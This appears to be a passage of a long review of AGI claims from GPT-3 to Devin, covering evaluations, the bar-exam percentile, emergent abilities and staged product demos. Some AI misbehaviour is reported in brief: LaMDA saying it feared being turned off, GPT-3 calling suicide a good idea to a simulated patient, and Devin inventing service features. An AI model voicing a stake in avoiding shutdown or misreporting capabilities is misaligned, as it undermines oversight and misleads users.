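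Chalmers qualified his claim, noting that GPT-3's work was full of mistakes and that there were surely things a language model could not do in principle, perhaps including perception and action. He thought developers might overcome these limits by connecting the model to other mechanisms. He expected human-level AGI to be "probably decades away", though sooner than he had previously thought. He borrowed Gartner's terms, calling the summer of 2020 a peak of inflated expectations and predicting a trough of disillusionment.

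### LeCun and the Moon

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quotes him comparing it to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". Better aeroplanes can keep breaking altitude records, but none will reach the Moon, because aeroplanes need air to fly. The comparison makes LeCun's view clear, but it is not an argument for it, because it assumes that language models have a similar built-in limit.

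As evidence, LeCun cited a test by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former colleagues had co-founded. In *Doctor GPT-3*, Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire describe trying the model on tasks ranging from booking appointments to diagnosis. One patient asked for an appointment before 6 p.m., and a few messages later GPT-3 offered 7 p.m. Given a four-page table of insurance benefits, it found the $10 charge for an X-ray but could not add it to the $20 charge for an MRI scan. It missed a blood clot in the lung. In a test of mental health support, it told a simulated patient that suicide was a good idea.

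These are serious failures, and the Nabla team were right that GPT-3 was unfit for medical use, which OpenAI's guidelines already advised against. But they showed individual conversations and did not report how often each kind of failure occurred. The test also provides little evidence about LeCun's larger claim, which was a prediction about GPT-3's successors. It showed that GPT-3 was unreliable in October 2020, which Branwen and Chalmers accepted. The Nabla team, whose draft LeCun had read, had "no doubt" that language models would improve quickly.

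### Floridi and Chiriatti's three tests

In *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* (2020), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Massimo Chiriatti, of IBM Italia, called the idea that GPT-3 was the beginning of general AI "uninformed science fiction". They thought it wrote better than many people but was only as intelligent as an old typewriter.

They supported this with tests of mathematics, meaning and ethics. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the answer to x + 40000 = 100000. When asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it responded with a rambling dialogue between a man and a boy. When asked for its opinion of black people, it produced racist text.

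*Imitating Imitation* challenges what Floridi and Chiriatti inferred from the first two results. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's poor scores on long numbers. GPT-3's success with three-digit numbers was more interesting, because OpenAI had searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems and found only two of them with answers. GPT-3 must have learned something more general than a list of answers, even if it failed on longer sums.

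The shoe question had a simpler flaw. Its prompt ended with a stray closing quotation mark, which made it look like a line of speech from a story, so GPT-3 continued the story. In the essay's test, the much weaker GPT-2 also wrote dialogue when given the same text. When the text was labelled as a question and the word "Answer" was added, GPT-2 replied "One" and attributed the remark to the journalist H. L. Mencken. Floridi and Chiriatti also did not report their settings or how many attempts they made, so readers could not tell whether GPT-3's answer was typical.

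Floridi and Chiriatti treated the shoe question as a form of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. In their view, failing such a test shows that a machine is not intelligent, but passing does not show that it is. This position is consistent, but it means that their tests could only count against GPT-3.

### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

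Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested whether GPT-3 understood everyday situations, including the one in which it treated grape juice as deadly. Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague with access to the model, ran the prompts for them. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) doubted that GPT-3 was an important step towards AGI, which they defined as broad, human-like reasoning without training for each task. They concluded that it learned "correlations between words, and nothing more".

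The article illustrates this with six examples, all failures. In one, someone needs to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3 has them saw the door in half. In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

Marcus and Davis also published their complete results. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests, of which they marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, and had also tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of those prompts.

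Readers objected that this selection also made the individual examples misleading. Marcus and Davis might have dropped a hundred good answers for each bad one they kept. If AI Dungeon and GPT-3 had always given the same answers, GPT-3 would have failed every test on the list, however good it was in general. The 71 successes therefore mostly reflect differences between the two systems and randomness in their answers.

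The full list also shows that, for two of its six illustrations, the article printed a failure when another run of the same prompt had succeeded. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most likely next token and once with some randomness. On the second run of the dining table prompt, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The prompt for another illustration, in which a guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette and the text then shifts to the history of a cremation association, also succeeded on its other run.

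Some of Marcus and Davis's marking was questionable too. One prompt describes a diner who has no spoon and tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. They marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt had no obvious sensible continuation.

In a blog post that Mind Matters (2020) quoted, the developer Kevin Lacker explained that users could get "tremendously creative and compelling stuff" from GPT-3 by discarding the less coherent outputs. Marcus and Davis instead discarded the more coherent ones, but they disclosed it. Even selected this way, a few dozen blunders on simple questions are enough to show that nobody could rely on GPT-3, as they argued, but not enough to show that the model had learned only correlations between words, because that claim also has to explain the successes.

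### Nonsense questions

Lacker's own test, described in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, raised a different problem. He used the standard question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested, to avoid the charge of choosing a flattering one. GPT-3 correctly answered how many eyes a giraffe has and who was president in 1801. But it also answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that "you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle". Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could not object to a question or admit ignorance.

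OpenAI's prompt contained five sensible questions, each with a direct answer, and GPT-3 had continued the pattern when asked nonsense questions. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, wrote a new prompt in which he explained that the AI answers normal questions but responds to nonsense with "yo be real", and added two examples. GPT-3 then began to reject the nonsense.

Because Cammarata might have been lucky, the blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a longer version of the prompt on many more questions. GPT-3 caught 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing one about the volume of a square, and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. But it dismissed five of the ten questions that made sense but had no knowable answer, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Caesar. It also rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, apparently because one of the nonsense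 examples mentioned both Hawaii and rainbows.

Davis (2022) later suspected that, given prompts of this kind, GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sensible questions from nonsensical ones. The Hawaii and Cleopatra mistakes are consistent with this. Still, Lacker's original test had made GPT-3 look less capable than it was.

The blog post argues that a tester can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but can never prove that it doesn't, since another prompt might work. In their August article, Marcus and Davis reasonably replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work, though they had found that GPT-3 answered the grape juice problem correctly when it was given as a choice between "dangerous" and "safe". That correct answer is also weak evidence, since guessing between two options would be right half the time. The two sides were partly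 addressing different questions. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned should look for the best prompt, whereas a patient asking about a drug needs the right answer however they phrase the question.

### How the predictions turned out

Branwen's main prediction for the following years was right. Larger models kept improving and learned to do many things that GPT-3 could not. But Branwen was wrong about how the industry would react. In the essay's introduction, Branwen calls it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Later in the essay, Branwen asks whether GPT-3 would start a race to build models a hundred times larger and train them on video and images as well as text. The answer, "Roughly, yes", appears in an editorial note from October 2025.

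The improvement came partly from larger models, but developers also trained models to follow instructions and to work through problems step by step, and connected them to search engines and other software. The improvement therefore isn't a clean test of the strong scaling hypothesis. By 2024 there were reports that the gains from scaling were slowing. Chalmers's suggestion that developers would combine language models with other mechanisms describes what happened better than Branwen's picture of ever larger networks.

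The specific failures that critics published in 2020 have mostly disappeared, but Marcus and Davis's general warning about reliability lasted much longer. Later models handle equations far harder than Floridi and Chiriatti's. In 2023, GPT-4 passed all three editions of Poland's final medical examination that researchers gave it, averaging about 80%, although an exam does not test whether a system is safe with patients. After the 2020 criticisms, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published his own examples of GPT-3 answering nonsense. According to a comment on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, the models behind ChatGPT apparently got those examples right but still often made things up.

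Language models also became much better at passing for people. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, had people chat online with a hidden partner and guess whether it was human. With its best prompt, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, passed in 20%, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The judges relied mainly on writing style and social manner, so the result is weak evidence about intelligence. Floridi's later paper, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, still describes language models as "understanding nothing" of the text they handle.

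LeCun was right that GPT-3 was a poor conversation partner, but his comparison with the Moon is harder to judge. If a future system reaches human level after much more training and with many tools attached, he can say that it took a different approach, and Branwen can reply that it still has a scaled-up language model at its core. LeCun acted on his view in November 2025, when he announced that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, to found a business developing AI that learns how the physical world works. Marcus was still arguing in 2025 that scaling would not produce AGI and that developers would need to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

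## GPT-4 and the "Sparks of AGI" paper, 2023

In May 2022 Google's laboratory DeepMind introduced Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI* (2022) put the number of tasks at more than 600 but expressed a fear that humans would never achieve AGI. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, replied on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He labelled this his opinion and followed it with a list of needs, printed by The Next Web, that included smarter memory and "innovative data" as well as bigger models. The Gato paper, *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), of which de Freitas was a senior author, had the much more modest aim of finding out whether one system could learn many tasks and then pick up others with little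 extra data. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* judged that it had succeeded, but questioned how far the result could be generalised to AGI. According to The Decoder, Gary Marcus responded that he would take his children straight to a neurologist if they routinely made errors like Gato's.

A month later Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, claimed that the company's experimental chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. The Washington Post broke the story (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*). Lemoine had started chatting with LaMDA the previous autumn to test it for hate speech. He said that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics (BigDATAwire, 2022, *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims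 LaMDA is Sentient*). Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and had fired him by the end of July (Prater, 2022, *Google's AI chatbot*). His evidence was a set of conversations, including one in which LaMDA said it was a person and was afraid of being turned off (*LaMDA Comes Alive?*). Lemoine explained that he had joined several sessions together and edited some of his own prompts, but none of the replies (Lemoine, 2022, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*). Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers agreed on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

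The tendency to read a mind into fluent text is called the ELIZA effect, after the 1960s program that did slightly better than GPT-3.5 in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. The best-known version of ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote, imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words and turned the user's statements into questions, so "I am unhappy" might produce "How long have you been unhappy?" Some users confided in it even though they knew it was a program. LaMDA was far more capable, but its replies were also weak evidence of a mind. It had learned from human writing, in which people constantly describe their hopes and fears, so it would probably have produced such replies whether or not it felt anything. In a 2023 New York Times story that Khaleej Times reprinted, the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik said that everybody anthropomorphises complicated machines,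 including people who work in the field.

Hardly anyone outside Google could talk to LaMDA, but in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Its users could say what they wanted instead of giving the model a pattern to continue. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) credit this change with opening language models to people who knew nothing about writing prompts. Millions of people could now have the kind of conversation that had persuaded Lemoine, and many of them were waiting for the next model.

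### What Microsoft's researchers tested

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that month, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper that described the model as an early but incomplete version of an AGI system. Two scholars went further that year and declared in an essay that AGI was already here.

Bubeck's team had six months to test an earlier, unrestricted version of GPT-4, before OpenAI fine-tuned it for release, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). Microsoft was then building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. The company said the public version was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested.

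"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. They described a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Bubeck's team defined AGI as having these abilities at or above the human level. They reported that GPT-4 was poor at planning and could not learn from experience, so it did not meet their definition.

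In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast recorded that month, Bubeck explained why the team had questioned GPT-4 interactively instead of relying on benchmarks. They did not know what was in its training data, so the answers might have been included. Google had hidden an identifying code in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, to reveal whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that the training data included all of BIG-Bench, although reproducing the code only proves that it included some text containing the code. He also thought existing benchmarks were too easy, and useless for open-ended work such as writing a film review, where a good answer may look nothing like the one in the answer key.

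Tests designed for people had a different problem, because they take some human abilities for granted. GPT-4 beat every human user of a website offering mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon. But interviewers don't check whether a candidate can remember today's work tomorrow, which GPT-4 could not do. Bubeck therefore thought it would be misleading to say Amazon could hire it.

### The unicorn and the eggs

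The paper's best-known example began one night when Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. GPT-4 wrote code for a crude but recognisable animal with a head, legs, a tail and a horn. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, but he could not be certain without the training data. In a more informative follow-up test, the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn. It put a horn back. Memorising a finished drawing would not have been enough for this, because GPT-4 had to work out from the code which shapes made up the head.

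Another task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top to make a flat base for the next layer. This is a sensible answer to a question that few people can ever have asked, and GPT-3 often got this sort of everyday physics wrong.

New questions of this kind make memorisation less likely, but they bring back the problem of selection, because whoever writes a question also decides whether to include it in the paper. Bubeck's impressions were stronger than his evidence. He called GPT-4 "absolutely superhuman at coding" and said he could not distinguish its understanding of other people's thoughts from an adult's. He had asked it for advice after an argument with his wife and felt he had learned something. Like Lemoine's evidence, this was one person's impression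 of a conversation. But Bubeck's claim was easier to support, because a system's output can demonstrate ability but can hardly demonstrate feelings.

The team were open about GPT-4's weaknesses. In the podcast, Bubeck went through the main ones:

- **Planning.** Given a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, GPT-4 could not work out which single digit to change to get a particular total. A person can try the digits one by one and find, for example, that changing the 3 to a 4 adds 7. GPT-4 picked a digit, failed, and then kept making mistakes to justify its choice.
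- **Arithmetic.** It could solve some Olympiad-level problems, yet made elementary mistakes when adding two numbers.
- **Invented facts.** It placed the McDonald's at Seattle's airport at gate C2 instead of B3. Bubeck did not know whether researchers would ever cure language models of such errors, usually called hallucinations.
- **Memory and learning.** Every session began from nothing, so a user who explained a new piece of software on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday.
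- **New knowledge.** It could not prove theorems that mathematicians did not already know how to prove.

Bubeck thought GPT-4 would count as a full AGI if it had memory and could learn, though he accepted that others would also require it to have a body.

### The criticisms and the replies

Marcus dismissed the paper as a press release "masquerading as science" in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so outsiders could not tell which of its answers were new. Marcus also relayed Ernest Davis's warning that OpenAI had started training its models on users' experiments, so a good test question might work only once. He asked whether a calculator might count as an early, incomplete AGI, but the comparison misses the point because the team's claim was about breadth, which a calculator lacks.

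Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accused big companies of using the format of a research paper for publicity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so it stood to gain if people believed that GPT-4 was close to AGI. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper showed "some interesting phenomena" before making "really over-the-top claims".

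As Sap pointed out, the researchers had acknowledged in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet strict scientific standards. They also wrote that GPT-4's pattern of intelligence was not human-like. Bubeck and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, told the New York Times that they had not known how to describe the system's behaviour. They chose "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

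The paper attracted wide attention. It came out in March, and Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) discussed it as news in May, after the New York Times story. By then few readers would have known about the caveats. Ringer's verdict seems fair. The examples were good evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in ways earlier models could not, but nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could measure how reliably it did so.

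Researchers had found that numbers inside language models correlate with facts about the outside world, and some took this as a sign of human-like intelligence. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) objected in *Position* that much simpler statistical models also produce such correlations, and nobody calls those models intelligent. Their objection does not affect the unicorn drawing, because Bubeck's team judged GPT-4 by its output.

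### The bar exam

Many people were most impressed that GPT-4 had passed the US bar exam, with a score that OpenAI described as "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. The researchers who had run the simulated exam mentioned in a footnote that they had used a chart from a recent sitting. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, which is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February exam in Illinois. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than first-time takers.

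Martínez therefore compared the same score with those of other groups. For first-time candidates, he assumed that scores follow a bell curve around their average of 287.6. For qualified lawyers, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
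| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but his results section gives the 45th, which fits his table of scores.

He then checked the score itself by repeating the multiple-choice part, and GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost the same as the original 75.7%. Its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% (the 64th percentile of first-time candidates) when it was simply asked to answer the question to 79.5% (the 87th percentile) when it was given worked examples and detailed instructions. The essay score was less certain, because the graders were lawyers without the official training or marking guide, and they compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland whose marks were unknown.

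The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that Martínez thought the fairest comparison was with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with practising lawyers. Neither comparison puts GPT-4 in the top 10%, but it still passed. OpenAI's models also rose from about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 62nd in a single generation, and OpenAI could have published that improvement without exaggerating.

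### Did abilities appear suddenly?

Bubeck was also struck by how abruptly abilities seemed to appear. He described a Google experiment in which a model could suddenly translate at about 60 billion parameters and explain jokes at about 500 billion. If such jumps are real, the next model might gain almost any ability without warning, which makes bold forecasts easier to believe.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It called them emergent because nobody could predict them by extending the trend from the smaller models. One was telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of this, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without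 the redesign they had suggested. A model's failure at one size was therefore poor evidence that larger models of the same kind would fail too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities seemed to emerge suddenly mostly because of how researchers scored answers. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and each token has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of a correct answer is p^10.

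| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, the model gets much better but its score stays near zero. Then an improvement from 90% to 99% per token lifts the score from 35% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real tokens are not independent, but they found the same pattern when they tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplication and addition problems. When they counted how many tokens were wrong, they saw a steady improvement instead of a jump. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

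Multiple-choice tests have a similar threshold. If a model's probability for the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 45% to 55%, the model has changed only slightly, but its score on that question goes from zero to one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities another researcher had identified by hand in BIG-Bench appeared under multiple-choice or exact-match scoring.

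Wei and colleagues had already accepted that exact matching could hide gradual progress. They had also measured the loss on six of the tasks and found that it improved while the scores were still flat. But they considered this an incomplete explanation, because it did not let anyone predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, denies that the abilities "evaporate" and objects that Schaeffer and colleagues set too high a threshold in part of their analysis. The 92% does not depend on that threshold, because it comes from the hand-compiled list. *Agentic Large Language Models* still treated the question as open in October 2026.

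Schaeffer and colleagues have the better explanation of most of the sharp curves, but the abilities are still real. A program with one wrong character may not run, so fixing that character takes its user from having nothing usable to having something that works. Forecasts of the next model should rely on the finer measure, because the coarser score may leap after a modest improvement or stay near zero despite a large one.

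### The weaknesses since 2023

Bubeck considered the inability to prove new theorems the clearest test among the limits he listed, and he thought language models could plausibly overcome it. He was working at OpenAI by December 2024, when he and Tom McCoy of Yale were still debating whether scaling could produce the proof techniques needed for major open conjectures, in the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024). RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) predicted that experts would struggle to agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by AI.

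Mathematics left less room for such arguments, because others can check a proof. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that in 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model solved it. OpenAI later announced solutions to ten major problems at once. One was a problem that Gowers had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime, as he wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*

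Planning improved too, partly through a change Bubeck had proposed. He suspected that predicting words was good enough for training, but that a model needed some way to look ahead and revisit its mistakes while producing an answer. Developers have since trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and users of GPT-5.4 can choose how much of this the model does. Such a model can try each digit in Bubeck's sum in turn. Many systems can also run a program to do the arithmetic.

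Progress on memory has been less direct. Afridi and colleagues report that GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at a time and recent models can take in about a million. Software can therefore include notes from earlier sessions in a model's input. This saves the user from repeating information, but it is not equivalent to the model learning a skill.

Hallucination has lasted longest. Afridi and colleagues list it, along with sensitivity to the wording of prompts, among the problems that persisted from GPT-3 to GPT-5. In *Three years on*, written for ChatGPT's third anniversary, Marcus argued that the core faults are inherent in the technology, and hallucination's persistence supports him. He also doubted that language models would lead to AGI, but by 2026 they had done the thing on Bubeck's list that most resembled original thought.

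## Two misleading product demonstrations: Gemini in 2023 and Devin in 2024

On 6 December 2023, nine months after OpenAI launched GPT-4, Google announced a rival family of models called Gemini. The announcement included a video, "Hands-on with Gemini", in which a person draws pictures, handles objects and plays games at a table while a voice, apparently Gemini's, comments and answers questions. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* described "a remarkable back-and-forth" in which the AI seemed to respond to speech and video in real time. The video had 1.6 million YouTube views by then.

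Google's staff filmed the hands, took still frames from the footage and gave them to Gemini with typed prompts, so the conversation shown in the video never took place. According to Deseret News (2023), Google gave this explanation to Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that the voice asking the questions was reading out the typed prompts.

In a note with the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. But viewers could not have guessed from the note that Gemini had received no speech or video as input.

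### Rock, paper, scissors

In one scene, a hand silently makes a series of gestures, and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. On the day of the launch, Google published a prompt for this scene in *How it's Made*, a guide for developers by Chen (2023), one of its creative directors. Chen first showed Gemini a photograph of each gesture separately. It described paper as an open right hand, rock as someone knocking on a wooden door, and scissors as the number two. Gemini gave the right answer when Chen supplied all three photographs together and asked, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game."

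The hint made the question much easier, since few games use those three hand shapes. Naming the game from three photographs was still a good result for 2023, but it is a different ability from working out, unprompted, what a moving hand is doing.

A cup-and-ball game took more preparation. Chen numbered the cups' positions, wrote the ball's location as "empty, empty, ball", and showed Gemini two swaps with the correct result of each. Gemini then identified a third swap from the pictures and worked out where the ball had gone. Chen admitted that Gemini would not always succeed and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it, but gave no success rate.

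Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video at a conference a few days later. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that it was "completely real", as were all the prompts and responses. Her claim may be fair for the responses, which Google said it had only shortened, but it is much less convincing for the prompts. Gizmodo (2023) pointed out that Gemini had needed longer and more careful prompts than those in the video. The rock, paper, scissors scene left out the hint altogether. Google deserves credit for publishing Chen's guide at the same time as the video, although most people who watched the video on YouTube would never have read a blog for developers.

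Nobody outside Google could check the results at the time. Gizmodo thought Google had probably used Gemini Ultra, the most advanced version, which it did not plan to release until 2024. OpenAI demonstrated the ability Google had simulated only months later, though the Gemini video had given viewers no good reason to expect it so soon. In May 2024, OpenAI showed its model GPT-4o holding a live spoken conversation while using video from a phone's camera.

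### Devin and the freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin was an agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next one. Its tools were a code editor, a web browser and a command line. Cognition (2024) said on X that Devin had passed engineering interviews at leading AI companies and had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers.

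Wu (2024), the company's chief executive, presented a video of one of these jobs in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. In the video, Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model, samples the results and compiles a report. People on X and Reddit declared that software engineering was dead as a career, according to The Information's *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?* (2024).

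A month later Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through the video step by step. Brown used AI to write code himself, but he objected to Cognition's claims. He began with the client's request. The client wanted to run the models in a particular repository (a project's collection of files) and had asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", meaning on a computer rented from Amazon. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reported that Cognition had given Devin only the sentence about running the models and told it to work out the rest. Devin therefore never produced the instructions, the only thing the client had asked for.

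Brown then found that the bugs Devin fixed were its own mistakes. They were in a file that Devin had created, which did not exist in the client's repository. The task needed little new code anyway, because the repository's instructions still worked after a small change. Brown also criticised the quality of Devin's code, which included a clumsy routine for reading files where a standard one would have worked.

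Brown did the job in about half an hour, whereas Devin appeared to take more than six hours, judging by the times shown in its chat. This comparison is weaker than the others, because those times may include periods when Devin was waiting for a person. A slow agent can also be useful if it is cheap. But Brown's main point doesn't depend on how long Devin took. Cognition had said that Devin completed real jobs on Upwork, and its video showed Devin doing something else.

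Cognition was still using its slogan, calling Devin an AI software engineer, when it put the product on general sale in December 2024 (Orosz, 2024, *The Pulse #118*). In its most detailed later assessment, *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), Cognition does not mention the Upwork video, but it substantially qualifies the slogan. It describes Devin as "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution" and says that Devin cannot take an ambiguous project from start to finish using its own judgement, as a senior engineer could.

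### What 13.86% measured

Cognition had better evidence than the video. Wu also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, describes a test of Devin on 570 problems, a random quarter of the benchmark. For each problem, Devin received a description and a copy of the project, and had 45 minutes to work without human help. It solved 79 (13.9%). The best earlier system had scored 1.96%, or 4.80% when told which files to edit. The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about three percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap.

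Cognition acknowledged that Devin's score was not strictly comparable with those of earlier systems. Those systems were language models that had to produce a change from the text they received, whereas Devin could explore the project, run its code and try again. Devin took more than ten minutes on 72% of its successful attempts, which suggests that trying again helped. The score therefore reflects both Devin's model and its harness, the software around the model. It is reasonable to measure the two together in a product, but the result doesn't show that Cognition had a more intelligent model than its rivals.

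The tests checked only whether the code worked, and many of the successful changes were a single line. But a few problems were practically impossible, because the tests required an error message whose exact wording was not in the description. Cognition also published Devin's changes so that others could inspect them. The reported success rate was sound, and it meant that Devin, which Cognition called "the first AI software engineer", failed on 86% of the problems.

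### Customers' trials

Three developers at the research company Answer.AI spent a month giving Devin their own work. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, listed all 20 tasks and how each turned out:

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
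| Changing an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin did well at first. It copied data from the note-taking program Notion into a Google spreadsheet, and guided its user through the menus to give it access. But it successfully completed none of the nine tasks involving existing code, and working on existing code is a large part of a software engineer's job. When Husain and colleagues asked Devin to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, it spent more than a day trying and invented features that the service lacked. They also couldn't tell in advance which tasks Devin would complete, so they had to check everything.

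Their tasks were not typical of all programming. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, an unusual tool that Answer.AI relies on. But a developer at another company, Liquid AI, had similar results with more ordinary work. *Testing Devin* (2024) describes ten tasks on a chat application, with one complete success and one partial success, at a total cost of $212. Across the two trials, Devin fully completed four of 30 tasks, or 13%. This is close to its SWE-bench score, but the tasks were too different for the match to mean much.

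The same developer was more positive in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025). The developer explained that Liquid AI had kept its subscription and that Devin was a useful assistant if users expected it to do 30–50% of the work, did the rest themselves, and broke large functions into smaller ones that were easier to test.

### Editing, easy tasks and hidden help

Editing can make a demonstration misleading. Google cut Gemini's delays from its video and made an exchange of typed text and photographs look like a conversation. An uncut recording or a live demonstration would have prevented this.

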